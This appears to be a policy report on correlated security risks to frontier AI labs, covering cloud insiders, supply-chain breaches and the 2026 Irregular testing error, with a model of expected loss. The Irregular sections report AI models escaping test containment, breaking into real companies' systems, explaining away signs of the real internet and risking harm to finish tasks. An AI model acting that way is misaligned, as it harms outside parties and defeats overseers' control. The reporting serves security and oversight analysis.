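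The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank, finds no mechanism for identifying flaws that several clouds share. When a researcher reports a problem at one cloud company, there is no established process for checking the others. The brief cites research showing that cloud services built independently can have similar flaws because their developers used the same open-source code or design.

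The Atlantic Council reports that cloud companies also do not fully disclose flaws that customers need not act on. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but each company decides what counts as critical. The public record therefore probably understates how many flaws the clouds have in common. The Review Board might have investigated the more serious flaws, but the US government dissolved it in early 2025.

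### Staff at the cloud provider

Cloud companies employ people who can enter their data centres, replace parts and administer the machines. A criminal or a foreign state could bribe or coerce one of these employees. A cloud company's executives could also order a theft, and they would have a motive if the company competes with a lab it serves, as several of Anthropic's suppliers do.

People have publicly disputed whether Anthropic promised to withstand such a theft. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Version 2.2 required models that needed its third level of protection, ASL-3, to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal their weights, including corporate espionage teams. It made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had access to systems that process weights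 or could request temporary access. The dispute depended on whether a cloud company's employee can be an insider.

On the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and this includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
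3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines there.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year, and a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it. His argument does not depend on these guesses, because his complaint was that the policy promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not that attacker was likely to attack.

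Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the clouds, without exception. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even if a senior executive supported the attempt. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 14 update to the policy, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

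Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote more explicitly that the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and said this was separate from Clinton's point. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft before AI became far more capable. His main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security good enough to stop most opportunists would contain that threat.

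Karnofsky read "insider" to include anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners were authorised to access the weights.

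That answer narrowed the exception, because Karnofsky had in mind people authorised to access the weights themselves, while the policy's definition covered insiders with access to *systems that process* weights. He acknowledged the difference but could not explain the wording. On his reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but is not authorised to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would seem to apply to that manager. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but said he was not confident.

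Another participant thought it would be nearly impossible. Amazon designed its Nitro system, which runs its cloud machines, so that no employee can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The counterargument was that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. A paper from Anthropic itself, cited in support, describes what data centres would need to resist physical attack, and according to Habryka, much of this is not yet standard practice.

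The two sides were partly describing different attackers. Nitro's restrictions are good evidence that Amazon can stop a lone administrator who tries to misuse an account, but weaker evidence that it can stop a skilled team with physical access to the hardware and an executive covering for it. The restrictions also cover only Amazon, so they don't show whether other cloud companies do as well.

Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic claimed the same level of protection in every cloud, but did not make clear what that level covered. Karnofsky came closer to explaining it, saying that Anthropic had not promised to protect the weights from executives at its cloud providers who had authorised access to them. It is not publicly known whether any executive has such access. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

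The argument was about Anthropic, but other labs that rent their computers face the same risk, including OpenAI, which rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This risk is less likely than a stolen signing key to affect several labs at once. An executive who ordered a theft would probably want one particular rival's model, and a corrupt technician may work at only one site. An administrator who served several customers would be more dangerous, but would still have to extract each lab's weights separately and keep the activity out of the cloud company's records.

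The provider's staff can still reach dedicated machines, because they normally maintain the building and the equipment. Using dedicated machines may reduce the number of people with a reason to be near them, which would make an unauthorised visit easier to notice. Confidential computing addresses the risk from staff more directly, because it is meant to hide data even from the machine's operator.

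## How failures spread through security vendors, software packages and data suppliers

Even a lab that owned all its computers would depend on other companies' software and services. Security products need deep access to a lab's systems to protect them. Developers install free software packages, which often install others automatically. Labs also give data, and sometimes keys, to suppliers that work for their competitors. Attackers have used all three routes since 2023, and OpenAI has reported losing credentials or customer data in two of the attacks.

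### Identity services and security software

Many companies use an identity provider such as Okta so that employees can log in once and then open all their work applications. An intruder with administrator rights in a company's Okta account may be able to get into any application connected to it. A cloud company's identity system poses a similar risk, but one Okta account can control logins to services at several clouds.

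In autumn 2023 an attacker used a stolen credential to enter Okta's customer support system. Customers sometimes sent the support team recordings of browser sessions to help diagnose faults. These recordings could include session cookies, which keep a user logged in, and anyone who copied them could take over the session without a password.

One of the customers was the password manager company 1Password. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2023) reports that a 1Password employee had sent Okta such a recording and then, on September 29, received an email listing the company's Okta administrators. The employee, who had not requested the list, alerted the security team. According to the security company ThreatDown, the attacker had already entered 1Password's Okta account with administrator privileges, but 1Password stopped the activity and found that no user data had been compromised.

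1Password at first suspected the employee's laptop, because Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened the recording. Okta disclosed on October 20, three weeks after the email, that its support system had been breached. A customer that trusted Okta's logs would have looked for the source of the intrusion in its own systems rather than in Okta's.

Security software can also cause a shared failure without any attacker. CrowdStrike sells software that watches a company's computers for signs of intrusion. On July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The software runs in the core of the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine instead of a single program. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but machines that had already crashed often could not restart, and staff had to repair many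 by hand.

A single mistake did so much damage because the update went to customers around the world at about the same time. Releasing it in stages would have limited the damage. The mistake caused an outage and no theft, but an attacker who controlled the same update system could have sent out malicious code with the same deep access. The crash affected only Windows. AI labs mostly train models on Linux machines, so a similar fault might have disabled a lab's office computers while its training continued.

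No frontier lab appears to have reported harm from either event. This is only weak evidence that none was affected, because labs rarely disclose which security vendors they use and have little reason to report a few crashed laptops.

In November 2026 1Password was itself the breached supplier. It began investigating on November 19 and disclosed the breach six days later. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that an intruder had taken over an employee's account on GitHub, a service where companies store and build their software. The intruder copied source code and put malicious code on 1Password's servers that downloaded records about some customers.

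Those records included names, email addresses and customers' last sign-in times, as well as data that 1Password's servers use to check passwords. A company representative said that nobody could log in directly with that data, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *1Password Discloses Breach via Employee GitHub Account* (2026). For a smaller group of customers, the intruder obtained tokens from invitation and account-recovery emails. A token worked only with a second check, such as a code sent by email, and 1Password lengthened that code from six digits to ten letters and digits.

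The intruder did not reach the contents of customers' vaults, the encrypted stores that hold their passwords. 1Password says it has no access to the account passwords and secret keys that open the vaults, so an intruder who controls its servers cannot find them there.

This protection depends partly on the strength of the customer's password. In 2022 hackers stole all the customer vaults of another password manager, LastPass. According to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach*, researchers later confirmed that someone had cracked vaults with weak master passwords, and the stolen credentials were linked to cryptocurrency thefts of more than $150 million.

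Encryption would also have protected 1Password's customers much less if the intruder had altered the app, because the app unlocks the vault on the customer's device. The intruder did get into the system 1Password uses to build and release software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *1Password Hit by Backend Breach via Hijacked Employee GitHub Account*, the company replaced the secrets stored there and said its apps and browser extensions were unaffected.

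1Password has not said how the intruder got the GitHub account or how many customers lost data. No published report names a frontier lab among those customers.

### Packages that install automatically

Most software is built partly from packages, which are components that other people publish, usually for free. A package manager downloads the packages a project needs, along with any others that those packages need. Unless the developers have fixed the exact versions, it may fetch a new release as soon as one appears. Code in a package can run with the same access as the developer or build machine that installs it. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a popular package may therefore get it onto machines at thousands of companies without attacking each company separately.

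In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to reach LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the Trivy compromise gave the group the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. In one, the attackers' code ran when a program loaded the package, and in the other it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

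Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. The Next Web reports that the versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. LiteLLM usually gets 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though not all of those would have been of the new versions.

Removing the package does not cancel the credentials it has copied. The security firm CloudSEK warns that stolen credentials can remain usable for weeks or months unless their owners replace them, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. A company that had a bad version installed for only a few minutes may therefore need to replace every key on the affected machine.

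OpenAI has reported two attacks through software packages, both in spring 2026. The first involved Axios, a JavaScript package. SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI as saying that an automated process for signing its Mac apps had downloaded and run a malicious version. The process had access to the certificate that customers' computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. With a copy of that certificate, an attacker could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the company found no evidence that its software had been altered or its systems compromised. It replaced the certificate as a precaution.

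About a month later, OpenAI had to replace certificates again. In May, TeamPCP released 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites and applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and some of the internal code repositories they could access. The malware copied what OpenAI called "limited credential material". The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps.

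OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced credentials and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no evidence of harm to the company's production systems or intellectual property, which would presumably include its model weights. OpenAI is the only source for these findings, but they are still the clearest public evidence that a poisoned package can get inside a frontier lab.

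Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* explains that the attacker exploited a mistake in how TanStack had set up its automated release system. The malicious versions therefore came from TanStack's own account with valid signatures, so the usual advice to install software only from its real publisher would not have helped. The malware also spread by itself, using credentials stolen from each victim to publish infected versions of the packages the victim maintained.

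Other labs could have installed the same packages, since both are very widely used. No other frontier lab appears to have published a comparable account. Those labs may have been unaffected, or they may have had incidents that they did not have to disclose.

GitHub, which many of these release systems depend on, suffered a related kind of attack the same month. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) traces it to a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, on an employee's device. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) describes that claim as broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub had no evidence that the attack affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories. OpenAI's Mac signing process ran on GitHub, so a deeper intrusion there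 could have reached at least one lab's software without touching that lab's own machines.

### Suppliers that hold several labs' data

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and The Next Web also lists Google. Mercor may need to know what each lab wants its next models to learn and how the lab judges a good answer. When Mercor was breached in March 2026, a single attacker may therefore have obtained secrets from several competing labs.

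Mercor confirmed to Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM, and said that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Nolan says the reports that the breach exposed labs' datasets and details of their secret projects are unconfirmed.

The figure of four terabytes comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. The Next Web presents the figure as Mercor's own finding, but then attributes the details to court filings and the hackers. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that somebody took data, but they don't establish how much. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the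 data, although researchers think it had begun working with TeamPCP.

The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to what the labs lost. About three quarters of the claimed total is recorded video interviews and identity documents. Their theft would be serious for Mercor's contractors, more than 40,000 of whom may have had personal details exposed, but the files would be of little use to a rival lab. A short document on how a lab selects its training data could be more useful to a competitor than terabytes of video.

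Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Anthropic had not commented publicly by April 4. Neither account lists model weights among the stolen data, and a training-data supplier would not normally need a copy of the weights.

In an earlier breach, in November 2025, an attacker copied data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse visits to the website for its API, the service through which developers use its models. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the stolen data, but no passwords, API keys or conversations. The stolen details could still help an attacker write convincing fake emails to OpenAI's customers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and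 gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

Other suppliers hold keys that belong to the labs' customers. On October 16, 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores its users' keys for several AI companies. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the attack. A thief could use these keys to send requests to all three companies' models and leave the customers to pay. The keys do not give access to the labs' internal systems, but OpenCode believed that the attackers wanted the models' answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. That would harm the labs as well as the customers.

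Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms, including OpenCode, that reported security incidents between October and early November. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that someone tested two of the stolen keys within 30 minutes of their theft, then waited days before using them heavily. One key received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours and the other about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Together they ran up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. The delay gave the owners several days to cancel the keys before most of the damage, provided someone told them about the theft.

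Wiz found no common flaw behind the 14 incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to a single group. The incidents may be correlated failures without a common cause, with different attackers copying a technique because stolen AI access has become easy to sell.

### Fireworks AI and its customers

The Fireworks breaches are the best-documented case in which access stolen from one AI supplier exposed several of its customers. Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, said in its first notice that an intruder had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables from customers' model evaluation jobs. Programs often store passwords and keys in these variables. Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets.

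On November 9 it reported more serious losses. According to David, the update said the attacker had obtained datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited number of accounts. This supports the reports that the stolen data included model weights, but it does not show whose models they were.

In the second intrusion, on October 24, the attacker came in through Fireworks's outside cloud provider and ran an unauthorised program on the development machines. UNN reports that it exposed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Replacing the first set of stolen credentials could not have blocked this intrusion, because the intrusion began at another company.

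The three customers that publicly traced incidents to Fireworks lost different things, largely because they had given it different kinds of access. Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use. On October 7, a day after Fireworks noticed that its credentials had been misused, an attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alerts did not go off, probably because the login looked genuine. Fireworks notified Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the connection.

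Notion used Fireworks to sort the questions people asked its AI assistant and to answer some of them. Fireworks told Notion about the breach on November 2. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Notion first thought the stolen files contained only artificial test data. Notion still cut off Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning. On November 6, Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and two days later the companies had a confirmed list.

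The stolen records were transcripts of conversations with Notion's assistant from less than 1% of its workspaces. Most had no names attached, but they contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords and keys. The records were stolen after they had left Notion's own systems, which remained secure.

At Cursor the attacker went further, starting with a key held by Fireworks and ending with the tampered Claude Code extension. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that the key opened coding records, mostly from 2025, containing credentials that gave access to several of Cursor's online business tools. In those tools the attacker found old code, customer support data and more credentials. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place the extension in Cursor's marketplace,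 where it stayed for about 11 hours.

Cursor had made the Fireworks key read-only, so the attacker could not use it to change anything. The breach still spread because the files it gave access to contained more powerful credentials. To judge how much a supplier's key can expose, a lab would have to check the files' contents as well as the key's permissions.

The altered extension reached at most 5,000 users and was designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor removed the extension, rebuilt the marketplace and moved its AI work away from Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor.

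The Cursor incident was connected to two frontier labs, Anthropic and xAI. The attacker used Anthropic's name and software to deceive developers but did not compromise Anthropic's genuine extension, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Cursor belongs to SpaceX, which also owns xAI, but no published account reports that the breach reached xAI's systems.

### What the attackers reached

None of these events is publicly known to have exposed a frontier lab's closed weights. Most of the suppliers had no obvious need for a copy of the weights, so a thief would have had to use stolen credentials to get further into a lab. The attack on OpenAI through TanStack came closest to making this possible, but OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had done it.

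Extortion groups stole AI models, source code and research from several businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to Google threat researchers cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The businesses were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, and the article names no frontier lab among them.

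The table compares how far each event spread and what limited it.

| Event | What it reached | What stopped or limited it | Known effect on frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2023 | Support files and 1Password's Okta account | A 1Password employee noticed an unexpected email | None known |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows machines | CrowdStrike withdrew the update; staff repaired machines | None known |
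| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Contact details of OpenAI's API customers | Mixpanel held no passwords, keys or conversations from OpenAI | OpenAI lost customer data |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Credentials at many companies; data at Mercor | Removal of the packages, though copied credentials could still work | Meta paused work and OpenAI investigated; losses unconfirmed |
| Axios package, spring 2026 | OpenAI's process for signing Mac apps | Removal of the package; OpenAI replaced its certificate | Possible exposure of OpenAI's certificate |
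| TanStack, May 2026 | Two OpenAI employees' devices and some code repositories | OpenAI isolated the devices and replaced credentials | OpenAI lost limited credentials |
| GitHub, May 2026 | About 3,800 internal repositories | GitHub isolated the employee's device | None known |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Uber, Notion and Cursor data; incomplete customer weights | Customers cut off access and replaced credentials | A tampered copy of Anthropic's extension; no known breach of a lab |
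| 1Password, November 2026 | Customer records and source code | 1Password did not hold the keys to customers' vaults | None known |

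## The 2026 testing error that affected four labs

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' computer systems while taking security tests. All four labs used the same tester, Irregular, and its test environments had internet access when they should have been offline. No outside attacker took part. This is the clearest documented correlated failure among frontier labs, because one supplier's error affected all four, and each lab has confirmed its own case.

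### How the tests went wrong

Before releasing a model, labs want to know how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Irregular builds simulated company networks to test this. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on the simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Labs switch off many of a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them, so the tests are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

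Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online, and neither company knew. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Lahav had given few technical details by November, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which setting was wrong.

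Irregular made a second mistake in one of the exercises when it invented a target company whose name matched the domain of a real website. Its usual check for existing companies missed the match. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful of them the model targeted the real site.

### What the four labs reported

Anthropic has published the most detail. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that ended in break-ins. It grouped these into three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company. In those four, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm. In another run, harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped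 once it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, though it may be counting a different set of tests.

Anthropic's first count was too low. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. The first search had missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, which is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

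The other three labs have said less:

- OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had broken into one real website, mistaking it for the fictional target with the same name.
- Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's service, as Pardesi and Dey, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report.
- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and searches for that name led Gemini to the other two.

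Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from several points in the transcript.

Adding up these reports would not give a reliable number of victims, because two labs may be describing the same one. Irregular says models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain. Its August account gave no total, which drew criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. No other lab appears to have published a search as large as Anthropic's, and even Anthropic missed an incident the first time.

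### From the first incident to Google's confirmation

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic first reported | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | The Business Times |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a separate incident at Hugging Face | Anthropic |
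| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and halts its cyber tests | Anthropic |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected companies | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses its incident | OpenAI |
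| August 5 | Meta confirms its incident | Pardesi and Dey |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes its own account | Irregular |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents | The Business Times |

Accounts differ on when the incidents began. Anthropic said in July that its earliest incident dated from April, then in September revised the date to January. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May, which fits Google's cases but not Anthropic's earlier ones. OpenAI and Meta gave no dates when they announced their incidents. Anthropic's revised date means that at least some of Irregular's tests had unintended internet access from January, and nobody acted on it until late July.

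### One cause or several

Over seven weeks, each of the four labs announced what its own model had done. The models and most of the details differed, so at first these looked like separate failures. News was already circulating of another incident, in which OpenAI's models really had broken out of a sealed environment, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that frontier models in general were learning to escape.

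Irregular and Google each held back information that would have corrected this impression. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular had already told Google in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. A week later, Irregular said it had timed its own account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet made any. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

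On August 5, Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. On August 14 it said that all the public cases shared one underlying issue, and on September 18 it added Google's case. Constantin argues that four labs independently losing control of their models would mostly be news about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. The four labs' reports are closer to one observation than to four for estimating how often testing fails in this way.

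"Same issue" is an overstatement, however. Irregular traced the cases to a single test scenario, while Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The accounts are consistent if the open internet connection was the common cause and the matching name explains only some of the break-ins. Closing the connection would then have prevented all of the incidents, including those that changing the name would not have stopped.

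The models' behaviour also mattered. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but it revised this view in September after a longer investigation. Anthropic now thinks its models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were too willing to risk harm to finish the task. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

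Irregular, by contrast, thinks the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could get in easily. Both views can be right, since most frontier models may have been able to break in but probably differed in how readily they would do it. The same supplier error could therefore be much more dangerous with one lab's model than with another's.

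### How one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic started its review because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. In a test that OpenAI ran itself, without Irregular's involvement, its models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the two cases as the same. OpenAI's models got past a barrier, while Irregular's tests were missing one.

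OpenAI's disclosure still helped uncover Irregular's error. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, found the first three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a failure in OpenAI's own tests, separate from the one OpenAI had disclosed eight days earlier. Google also learned of its incidents from Irregular.

Because the four labs shared a tester, the error affected all of them, but the warning could also reach them quickly. If each lab had used a different tester, the others would have learned much less about their own tests from Anthropic's discovery. They depended on Irregular to pass on the warning, and no public source shows whether it had a duty to do so.

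The repair also affected more than one customer. Lahav told Bloomberg that fixing the problem was straightforward and took less than a day. Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Real attackers use the internet, however, and Irregular itself argues that some tests are unrealistic without it.

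The problem took too long to discover, with about six months passing between the January incident and Anthropic's review. Anthropic acknowledged that checking connections beforehand and monitoring test logs in real time would have exposed it sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins either. In Irregular's defence, logs from these tests are full of simulated attacks, so a real one is hard to pick out, especially when it comes hundreds of steps into a run.

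At least one similar incident was detected faster. On July 25, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving one or more models from another lab. AISI had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause. The incident was separate from Irregular's, but it also involved a single tester's setup affecting more than one lab.

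### What the labs did not lose

Irregular's error mainly harmed outside companies, whose data and credentials the models took. None of the four labs has reported losing model weights. Anthropic says its tests ran on dedicated systems with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, and that Claude did not copy itself out. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached customer systems or leaked customer data. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but no public evidence contradicts them.

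The case is therefore evidence about containment during testing, where one supplier's mistake let four labs' models reach systems that should have been off limits. It does not show that a thief could have used the same mistake to steal the four labs' weights. The mistake let models out of the test environment, but stealing weights would require access to the systems where the labs store them.

An intruder at Irregular would be more dangerous if the firm had employee-like access to the labs, such as Anthropic is giving METR. Bloomberg quotes Sequoia Capital as saying that Irregular works inside frontier labs and has "unprecedented access". But Sequoia is promoting a company it has invested in, and it is unclear from the quote whether the access includes model weights.

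## When correlation changes the expected loss

Irregular's error affected four labs within a year. Whether four labs failing together is worse than the same four failing in different years depends on how the harm adds up. The expected loss is the average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability, and correlation can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

To isolate the effect of correlation, suppose each of four labs has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, whether or not the labs share suppliers. In practice, sharing suppliers may also change that probability. The 5% figure is illustrative, since no public data would support a real estimate.

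### The common-cause model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a similar problem. A plant may have several backup pumps, but the same maintenance mistake could disable all of them. Under guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, engineers group components that have a high potential to fail from the same causes, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. One could group labs the same way, by cloud company, identity provider or software package.

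The earlier calculation for two labs also works for four. If *p* is a lab's total chance of failure, *c* is the chance of a common event that hits every lab, and *r* is the lab's chance of failing in a year without that event, then:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

If *p* is 5% and *c* is 2.5%, half of each lab's risk is shared, and *r* is about 2.6%. The table compares this case with no sharing and complete sharing.

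| Labs that lose their weights in a year | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18.5% | 12.1% | 5% |
| At least two | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5% |
| At least three | 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Average number of labs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average is the sum of the four probabilities above it. A year in which three labs lose their weights counts towards the first three rows, so adding the rows counts each of those labs once. As with two labs, correlation doesn't change the average.

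Correlation changes how the thefts are spread over the years. With complete sharing, thefts occur in only 5% of years, compared with 18.5% if the labs fail independently. But every theft then affects all four labs, an outcome 8,000 times as likely as it would be with independent failures.

### How much harm each extra theft does

Let *h*₁ be the harm done by the first theft in a year, *h*₂ the extra harm done by the second, and so on. Then:

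expected loss = *h*₁ × P(at least one) + *h*₂ × P(at least two) + *h*₃ × P(at least three) + *h*₄ × P(all four)

The four probabilities always add up to 0.20, so greater sharing lowers the first and raises the later ones by the same total. The expected loss falls if the first theft does most of the harm, rises if each theft does more harm than the one before, and stays the same if every theft does equal harm.

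Harm accelerates if, for example, it equals the square of the number of labs hit. One, two, three and four thefts then do 1, 4, 9 and 16 units of harm, so successive thefts add 1, 3, 5 and 7 units. With complete sharing, the expected loss is 5% of 16 units, or 0.80. The next table gives the results for this and four other patterns.

| How the harm grows | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
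|---|---|---|---|
| The first theft does all the harm | 0.185 | 0.121 | 0.050 |
| Each later theft does half as much as the first | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.125 |
| Every theft does equal harm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harm is the square of the number of labs | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
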